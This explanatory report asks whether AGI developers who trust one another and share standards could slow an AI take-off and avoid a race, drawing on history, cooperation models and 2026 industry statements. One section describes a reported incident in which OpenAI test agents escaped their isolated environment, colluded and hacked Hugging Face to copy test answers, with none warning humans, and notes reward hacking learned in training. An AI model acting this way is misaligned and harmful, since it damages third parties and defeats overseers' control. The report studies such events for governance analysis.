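# Could AGI developers who trust one another and share standards slow a take-off and prevent a race?

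## What is proposed and where the idea came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and many of their developers worry that AI systems may begin to design their own successors, and that capabilities may then climb faster than anyone can test or control them. A developer might want to slow down but feel unable to, because a rival would carry on. One proposed remedy is for developers to build trust in one another and agree in advance on how to handle AI that improves itself, so that they could go slower together than any of them would dare to go alone.

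The proposal is a chain of three claims, and each of them can fail.

1. Researchers who trust one another will not put a risky system to use on their own. Each holds back in the belief that the others are holding back too. One cheat is enough to break this. It also breaks, less dramatically, if the researchers keep faith with one another but a board, an investor or a government makes the decision.
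2. A shared standard for self-improving AI will stretch out the period in which AI overtakes its makers. A shared standard here means a rule of conduct that several developers accept, whether or not anyone can enforce it: for example, that staff must test each new system before it helps to build the next. Everyone could obey such a rule and the pace could hardly change, if the rule restrained a step that was never holding progress up.
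3. With trust and a standard in place, nobody needs to race. That is false if a developer outside the agreement keeps going at full speed, or if coming first is worth so much that members start to doubt one another.

Trust and shared standards can exist without each other. Developers might trust one another completely but never agree on a worthwhile rule. If a government inspects them, they might follow a good rule for years with no trust at all.

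### Take-off, self-improvement, race, deployment

Take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them, and it is called "slow" or "fast" depending on how long it lasts. AI has already made this transition on one narrow task. Whenever Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, releases a new version, its staff ask the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. The figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn against reading much into the 52-fold result, because the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Still, Claude went from just below a skilled human to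 far above one in eleven months. A full take-off would be the same change across all of AI research. Many writers call a fast take-off an "intelligence explosion", an older term that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define as an AI-driven acceleration that produces years of advances in months or less.

The usual explanation for how a fast take-off would happen is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer tried the first step of this process as an ordinary user. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he reports that a commercial AI trained a small language model from scratch after a single request, with no further help. When asked to improve the model, the AI tried and evaluated all kinds of changes,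 apparently with some success. But the small model was far weaker than the AI that had made it, so the process stopped there. It would have been RSI if the new model had been stronger and had then taken over the job.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is "full" when no step needs a human, but it is hard to say where partial RSI ends. At an October 2026 event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that was meant to list the conditions under which RSI would make sense, but its members first had to settle what they meant by the term. It is unclear, for example, whether a process counts if people only supply more hardware, or if they approve each step but at some point stop understanding what they are approving and go along because the AI argues that it is safe.

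A race here means competition in which each developer goes faster, or takes less care, than it would if its rivals held back. Much ordinary competition is not like this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an unusually plain example in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that the company aims its research at recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. In the same passage, Pachocki declined to endorse greatly accelerating AI research as the right choice for the research community as a whole.

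That leaves unilateral deployment, in which one developer puts a risky system to use without the agreement of the others. Deployment here includes internal use, which everyday speech would leave out, because the loop of AI improving AI research that drives a take-off runs inside the developer and needs no customers. A company that finishes a model better at AI research than its own staff and sets ten thousand copies to work on the next model has therefore deployed it, even if the company sells and announces nothing. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use the relevant systems internally first, that an improved system can go back into research almost at once, and that a good deal of automation could happen without outsiders knowing.

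AI systems can also do damage when only their developer is using them. OpenAI disclosed an incident of this kind in July 2026. About 1,200 of its internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working on cybersecurity tests and were supposed to be isolated from one another. They coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

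Researchers disagree about how much AI companies will keep to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. The most common counterargument, raised in ten interviews, was that companies will have to sell their systems because they need to show revenue to keep raising billions from investors. If the 17 are right, an agreement that covered only public releases would fail to achieve most of its purpose.

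### From Good to the Foresight meetings

The intelligence explosion is the oldest part of the idea. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design machines better than itself, so that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted by Conitzer). His argument does not cover how many rival groups might be building such machines or whether those groups could reach an agreement.

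Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building the open-source AGI project OpenCog, came closer to the present proposal, though not as close as their chapter headings suggest. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that anyone could guarantee that an AGI would treat people well, and looked for ways to improve the odds. One was to make the early stages of self-improvement relatively slow, with rich human involvement. To do this, they proposed that developers build AGIs with a strong motive to consult people and other AGIs whenever they modify themselves. They accepted that this might slow self-improvement.

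They also called for deep, consensus-building exchanges between people with divergent views, modelled on the scenario exercises that had helped to end apartheid peacefully. These exchanges were meant to settle which human values should guide an AGI, not when a laboratory may switch something on. The "mutually supportive community" among the nine ways is a community of AGIs, in which systems of similar power and similar ethics would correct a member that began to behave badly. The 2012 paper admits that this would be no protection against a member that suddenly raced ahead of the rest. It includes a slow take-off and consensus-building, but no pact between developers.

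Goertzel and Pitt's last recommendation was to build advanced AGI sooner rather than later, before there is so much technical infrastructure that people with little concern for ethics can rush ahead by brute force. They wanted developers to move quickly until self-improvement starts and then be patient. Both sides of the later argument can agree with part of this. Goertzel's 2026 essay argues against slowing down.

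A commitment addressed to developers came in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, brought researchers together at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. The resulting Asilomar AI Principles treat the two halves of the proposal separately. Under one principle, teams that develop AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Under another, systems designed to improve or copy themselves recursively must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Neither principle includes a way to check or enforce compliance. Conitzer, who remembers being at an Asilomar event that year, recalls camps of technology industry people, academic AI researchers and futurists. The academics wanted little to do with talk of intelligence explosions, since earlier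 generations had damaged the field's reputation by overpromising. Many of those present must have felt that promises about recursive self-improvement committed them to little.

On 13 October 2017 the AI company GoodAI held a workshop in Tokyo on how to avoid a race, with fourteen participants from companies, universities and research institutes. In their write-up, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership listed sufficient trust as a prerequisite for cooperation, then asked how to define or measure it. Their closest answer was predictability, because those who are open about their values and goals and act consistently form lasting alliances more easily. Some of the discussion suggested that it might be better to guide a race than to avoid it, since competition focuses effort and improves the best solutions, and the organisers decided to look for a new name for the public contest they were planning.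 The write-up left open the harder question of how to stay safe if some developers refuse to cooperate or nobody knows about them. Its working assumption was that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race for self-improving AGI might be fifteen years away, in 2032.

In *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* (2018), Worley argued for a self-regulatory organisation for AGI. This is a voluntary body through which an industry polices itself, usually by giving members benefits and shunning those who stay out. Worley's examples include the American Bar Association. Such a body could certify the safety work of AGI researchers, coordinate projects that would otherwise compete, and direct money to safety research. It would belong to no single company, university or country, and it would put people who understand AGI safety in charge before less qualified regulators stepped in. Worley also warned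 that the body might become a guild that shuts out qualified researchers, draw money and effort away from technical safety work, reward the wrong things, or make it look as though more was being done than was the case.

Worley used a numerical example to show the incentive to cheat. Two companies each spend $1 trillion on AGI, and the market is worth $4 trillion. If one company gets there first, it takes the whole market and makes a $3 trillion profit, while the other loses its $1 trillion. If they tie, each makes a $1 trillion profit. Each company can cooperate honestly or race in secret. If its rival cooperates, a company makes $3 trillion by racing instead of $1 trillion, and if its rival races, it makes $1 trillion by racing instead of losing $1 trillion. Racing is worth $2 trillion more in both cases, so only penalties above $2 trillion would change the choice. Worley suggested combining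 several measures to reach that total, including inspections, contractual fines, public condemnation, and the forced shutdown of any AGI that a company builds outside the agreement.

In these payoffs, each company makes $1 trillion if both race, the same as if both cooperate, so a race leaves neither worse off financially. Worley counts the harm to everyone else separately, as an infinite loss to humanity. Some of the penalties would require state power, Worley concedes, and militaries might be in the race too. Worley therefore does not expect self-regulation to be enough once states take part, and says the organisation might need an intergovernmental partner such as the United Nations.

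Over the same years the nonprofit Foresight Institute held a series of meetings on AGI strategy. The 2017 meeting drafted policy scenarios for different AGI arrival dates, and the 2018 meeting focused on coordination, mainly between the United States and China. In June 2019 about fifty people, including staff of DeepMind and Google Brain, met in San Francisco to look for concrete forms of cooperation. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues summarised the sessions in *Artificial General Intelligence*. In one, the policy researcher Brian Tse argued that developers could keep coordinating even if relations between their governments broke down, because AI researchers everywhere share practices and values. Tse proposed doing this through partnerships between laboratories, consortia and expert communities, and reported that no mechanism existed for Chinese and foreign developers to reduce risks together.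 Another session sketched a scheme in which AI chips would issue tokens as proof of training work, so that a sudden jump in the count would reveal a developer that was pulling ahead.

### A few companies with vast capital

All these proposals came from a community small enough to fit into a conference room. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Frontier AI companies (those training systems at or near the highest capability anywhere) now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that these companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. The $4 trillion market that Worley made up as an example no longer looks extravagant.

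The Tokyo workshop left open whether AGI would take a large, well-funded project or a few insights that a small group might have. So far, the evidence favors large projects. Pachocki describes most new algorithms as discoveries made while scaling up to larger computers. He recalls that OpenAI, from about 2017, sought far more computing power than it had planned because its leaders saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

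Because few companies can afford to compete, only a handful would have to agree, which is easier to imagine than an agreement among every AI laboratory in the world. But the researchers involved can promise less, because even if they trust colleagues at rival companies, they cannot commit their own companies' shareholders. Each company also has much more to gain by breaking the agreement.

Interest in sharing information has continued despite the change of scale. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share what they learn about it.

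### How much AI research AI does

The proposal has become urgent because AI now does part of the work of developing AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic concedes that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity. Chan and colleagues report a later, more relevant figure from Anthropic. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

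OpenAI published comparable numbers in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

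People still decide what to work on. At OpenAI they set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and choose whether to scale, pause or deploy. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours there needed at least one human intervention. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic staff collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, compared that step with the researcher's. The step from the best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the step from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' steps were judged better only about 20% of the time.

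An experiment from April 2026 followed the same pattern. Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

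Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products, and one outside test was less favourable. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research organisation tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Those tasks did not include training frontier models, so the result does not refute the developers' figures, but it makes it hard to believe that the work still left to humans is unimportant.

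Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Pachocki strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into RSI. The researchers interviewed in 2025 were more divided, largely by workplace. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove. People at the companies said that they had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out false. Sceptics replied that companies beholden to investors have reason to exaggerate.

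Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve RSI. Fifteen, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The figures from 2026 support this so far, because AI has advanced most at carrying out experiments. The interviews predate nearly all of those figures, and some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since. Field and colleagues found that the interviewees also disagreed on whether "red lines", fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, are a good way to govern RSI.

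Some researchers and company leaders think AGI developers can slow down together if they trust one another and share standards. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies backed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asks for the tools to do so. Others want the slowdown but think the money at stake and the rivalry between developers will break that trust, so only a rule that binds every developer at once can bring it about. A third group thinks slowing down is a mistake because it delays the benefits of AGI and gives less careful developers time to catch up.

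## The case that developers can hold back together

The argument that developers can slow down together starts from their shared fear of losing control of AI. In a comment on the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and employees of Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the statement. In most commercial races, one company's loss is another's gain, but AI that nobody can control would be a disaster for everyone, including the company that built it. Each developer therefore has a reason to prefer that they all go slowly rather than all rush.

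To hold back together, developers need their fear to be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the others share it, knows that they know this, and so on. A developer that is afraid but thinks its rivals are unworried will expect them to rush, and will rush too. The developers then need a shared standard that none of them finds too burdensome to meet. Each also needs signs that the others are meeting it, such as reports from outsiders with access to the work. A developer that sees these signs has less reason to hurry. When it slows down, its rivals can see that and have less reason to hurry too.

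### When holding back is rational

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, three OpenAI researchers worked out the conditions under which developers can hold back together (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). They considered two companies that can each cooperate, by keeping their investment in safety at an acceptable level, or defect, by cutting it to gain speed. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete for customers and inventions.

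Each company faces four possible outcomes. Let *a* be the value to it if both companies cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and its rival defects, *c* if it defects and its rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, then cooperating is rational when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

The left side is what the company can expect from cooperating, and the right side is what it can expect from defecting. In this analysis, trust is *p*.

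In Worley's example of two companies competing for a $4 trillion market, the values in trillions of dollars are *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1. Defecting is better whatever *p* is, so even complete trust would not help.

The shared fear changes this. If an accident costs each company $3 trillion whenever either one races, the values become *a* = 1, *b* = −4, *c* = 0 and *d* = −2, and cooperating is rational once *p* is above two thirds. Adding an enforceable contract under which a company that races alone must pay its rival $1 trillion raises *b* to −3 and lowers *c* to −1, so a *p* of just over one third is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why people who put their hopes in trust talk so much about danger. Trust can change a developer's decision only if the developer would rather hold back than race when its rival holds back too.

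Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely, one for each term in the inequality.

| Factor | What a developer has to believe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The others will probably hold back | A rival lets outside visitors into its laboratory and explains its release decisions |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains a lot if all hold back | Customers pay more for systems that they know are safe |
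| Low exposure | Holding back alone would not cost much | Joint research yields a cheap safety method, so a careful developer falls less far behind |
| Low advantage | Racing while the others hold back would not gain much | Fines and lawsuits eat into the profit from coming first |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses a lot if all race | Unsafe products bring burdensome regulation on the whole industry |

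The factors affect one another. If a company visibly trusts its rival more, the rival has a reason to trust it back, and distrust spreads the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which keeps a misunderstanding from starting a collapse of trust. They also favour opening up to rivals gradually, so that a company gains little by cheating at any one stage. Close competition makes cooperation harder, since a small gain in speed can decide who comes first.

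Companies can cooperate more easily when they deal with one another repeatedly, because each can punish cheating in later dealings. But Askell and colleagues note that if AI progresses very rapidly, development may be more like a game that the companies play only once. Recursive self-improvement could cause such rapid progress, so developers would have to build trust before a take-off. The analysis also assumes that companies deliberately choose whether to cooperate and can see what their rivals chose. Real companies might neglect safety without meaning to, or disagree about whether anyone has broken the agreement.

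### Going fast now and slowing down later

OpenAI adopted much of this thinking in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It argued that a slower take-off would be easier to make safe, and expected coordination among AGI projects "to slow down at critical junctures" to be important. Slowing down could matter even if the technical safety problems didn't require it, because society might need time to adapt.

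OpenAI also suggested in the essay that the most advanced projects might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. It said independent auditors should examine new systems before release, and perhaps review future systems before training begins. It also called for public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use, and pointed to the clause in its Charter about assisting other projects instead of racing them late in AGI development.

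Even so, the 2023 essay, which the Alignment Forum reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, said many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and the take-off to be slow. They thought an early arrival would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that a new method could exploit all at once. Goertzel and Pitt had given similar advice in 2012.

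A company that holds this view can build as fast as possible and still sincerely intend to slow down later, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is sincere. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a reply to OpenAI's essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical ExxonMobil promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. OpenAI's essay did not define a critical juncture or specify who would decide when one had arrived.

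### The Hugging Face incident

Many people in the industry came to see the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that it was time for developers to hold back. OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. To see their full ability, it ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never planned to release.

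The test environment had no direct internet access, only a channel for installing software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the software that ran this channel and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine that was online. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to the test problems. To cheat on the test, they broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, and copied solutions from its production database.

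Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, dates the first attempt to break out to 9 July and the attacks on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attacks, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company took a week to learn of the breach.

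OpenAI asked two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on that investigation, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack itself. In at least twenty transcripts, an agent considered in its written reasoning whether to join in this or other cheating. In three, an agent considered warning humans, but the investigators found no sign that any agent tried to.

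OpenAI's investigation suggested that training might have encouraged some of this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke through to the original, copied the answer and received the reward for success.

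The incident helps the case for cooperation because it gave rival developers a concrete example of what they feared. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But the incident also weakens the case, because cooperation depends on each developer being able to show the others that it is keeping to the standard. A company that takes a week to find out what its own agents have done cannot show this, however honest its staff are.

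OpenAI held back on its own for a while. On 20 July it shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with restrictions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, stopped for two weeks on the newest models meant for deployment. The computing power moved to other work, so overall progress probably slowed by less than two weeks.

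### "Pacing the Frontier"

Later in July, employees of the competing companies published their joint statement. Its web page at one point listed 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 signatories a day after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies.

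The statement's signatories ask only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to control how fast automated AI research advances. They want the option to buy time but are not yet asking anyone to slow down. They explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Researchers who might have doubted that people at rival companies cared could now read the names of some who did. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on 28 July. Anonymous signatures show that the worry is widespread, but they don't tell a researcher at another company whom to contact.

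Schulman also hoped that AI companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved. Of the comments displayed, this one comes closest to the original idea that developers could settle the matter among themselves.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, without halting training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

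Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a group of agents that behaved just as badly but were more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he thought every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own.

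His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
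3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Proposals to slow down date back to at least 2023. Amodei used to think they made little sense, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can now examine how failures arise and test ways to prevent them. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers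 intend. The public would also have more time to debate how to use the technology.

This answer fits OpenAI's older argument for slowing down late and gives a better reason for it, which is that extra time is more useful once there is something to study. However, it assumes that safety research will advance enough in a year or two to make a difference. It also requires developers to keep building and testing capable models while they slow down, so a rival would find it harder to tell that they had slowed down than if they had stopped completely.

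Amodei's second argument does not require a pact. Anthropic was founded on the idea of a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and commercial pressure makes the others copy it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), his November follow-up essay, explains how this works in hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

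Of the five factors, this reduces exposure, because a developer that behaves well gains staff and customers, which offset some of what it loses by being cautious. The mechanism is plausible in an industry where a few thousand researchers are so valuable. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's recruiting, and the mechanism only works for practices that candidates can see. A job applicant can easily find out whether a company publishes its safety tests, but not whether it is using a new model to speed up its own research.

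A further difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that a company can do more to raise other developers' standards if it is in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A developer that takes the race to the top seriously therefore has both safety and commercial reasons to stay ahead, which makes it harder to be the first to slow down.

### 12 September 2026

The other leading companies responded to the September essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. About an hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He had not joined earlier calls from across the industry for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder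 and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

With these endorsements, the common knowledge that employees had in July extended to the people who run the companies. But the endorsements were easy to make, and none of the four had yet agreed with the others on how much to slow down. In an interview released the same day as his endorsement, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Delaying a share sale is a greater sacrifice than posting on social media, so it is better evidence of intent, though a company might do it for several reasons.

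David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, doubted that the companies' calls to slow down were sincere. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, they were just trying to shape regulation in their own favour or influence the election. Sacks was hostile to the plan, but like Schulman, who was sympathetic to it, he wanted the companies to begin on their own.

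Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, offers a less suspicious explanation of why they might wait in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Even if the companies are sincere, investors push against slowing down, and AI shares fell in the week after the announcements.

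### What trust can do without a government

Researchers can carry out the early parts of the mechanism themselves. They can tell one another what they fear, sign statements, publish safety methods and choose employers who behave well. For example, 1,171 people at competing companies made their worry public without any change in the law. A single company can also let evaluators in, as Anthropic has since begun to do. But letting evaluators in partly replaces trust with inspection, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

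The rest of his plan depends much more on governments. Some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult for competitors and, he writes, will need government support. The third step is diplomacy. Amodei also accepts that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese developers that have not slowed will pull ahead.

OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

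Askell and colleagues found reason in other industries to expect that shared standards work better when a government regulator backs them. American nuclear power companies have an organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects them and spreads good practice. The chemical industry has a comparable programme, Responsible Care, which observers generally consider less successful. One possible reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful penalties.

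The strongest current version of the case depends less on trust than the early proposals did. Developers who trust one another can take the first steps, agree on what a good rule would be and ask for it together, which makes it easier for a government to act. They do not have to rely on trust to hold back a company that stands to gain trillions of dollars by racing. Amodei's November essay went further, outlining legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and describing several voluntary steps by Anthropic as a first move towards following it.

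## The case that trust is not enough and binding rules are needed

People who take this position mostly share the fears behind *Pacing the Frontier*, and some want a much longer slowdown than its signatories asked for. But they doubt that developers can achieve one by trusting one another. They argue that one mistaken developer can undo the restraint of the rest, that investors push even sincere people to keep going, and that private companies have no right to set the pace for everyone else. They want a limit that binds every developer at once.

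### One exception is enough

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, sorts strategies for surviving dangerous technology by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or a small group defects. A majority strategy needs most members of an existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries of the United Nations, but can still work if a minority refuses. A local strategy needs only one team with enough talent and money. Yudkowsky called unanimous strategies unworkable and thought majority strategies could sometimes work, given decades to build a movement. He was researching a local strategy at the time, studying how a single team could build an AI that stayed friendly to people.

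A pact between developers needs unanimous cooperation, although the group is small. If five companies can build a dangerous system, all five have to hold back, and so does any sixth that catches up. A statute needs only a majority in a legislature, and it can bind a company that would never have signed a pact.

It is tempting to think that a pact breaks only when somebody cheats. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that restraint can also break down when everybody means well. Suppose that several developers have similar new systems, and that these are in fact unsafe. Each developer tests its own system and puts it to use only if it is convinced that this is safe. Each has a 10% chance of getting the answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one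 of *n* developers goes ahead is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 10% for one developer, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Nobody has become more careless as the group has grown. There are just more opportunities for a mistake, and the outcome depends on whichever developer is the most optimistic. To get the risk with ten developers back down to 10%, each would have to cut its own error rate to about 1%. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the prize is worth.

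The curse matters here because trust doesn't prevent it. Trust reassures a developer that its rivals have good intentions, but in this example the curse arises even though they all do.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position partly defer to the group's view. They can pool their evidence and debate it before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can discount their own judgement, on the grounds that a developer who turns out to be the only one willing to go ahead has probably made a mistake. Or they can agree on a procedure, such as a vote, and follow the result even if they disagree with it.

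Developers who trust one another are well placed to do some of this. They could compare test results and vote before any of them uses a new system in its own research. If three of the five have to approve, the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system drops from 41% to less than 1%. Both figures assume independent mistakes, but companies that rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. The vote would then protect them less, though the 41% would also be an overestimate.

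The other remedies become difficult sooner. A developer can discount its own judgement properly only if it knows that others faced the same choice and held back, but companies often keep their strongest internal systems secret. Honouring a vote means that a company must let its competitors overrule it even when it is convinced its system is safe and expects to earn billions from it. Trust might be enough for the company to honour one such vote, but I would rely on a contract or a law for ten. Neither trust nor a contract constrains a developer that never joined the group.

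A regulator with a veto helps even if it is no wiser than the companies. Suppose it too has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system, independently of the developer's own mistake. An unsafe system then goes ahead only if both the developer and the regulator err, which has a 1% chance for each developer. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 41% to about 5%. But a veto will also stop some safe systems. Bostrom and his co-authors describe this reverse of the curse, in which any one party can block an action and the most pessimistic decides.

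Defenders of voluntary restraint can object that the arithmetic treats every mistake as final. People stopped OpenAI's agents after they got out in July, so perhaps careful developers can learn from one another's errors in time. This is reasonable for today's systems, but a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly examined the incident and concluded that stopping those agents gives no assurance about more capable systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who has the authority to halt AI development, reports the panel's conclusion.

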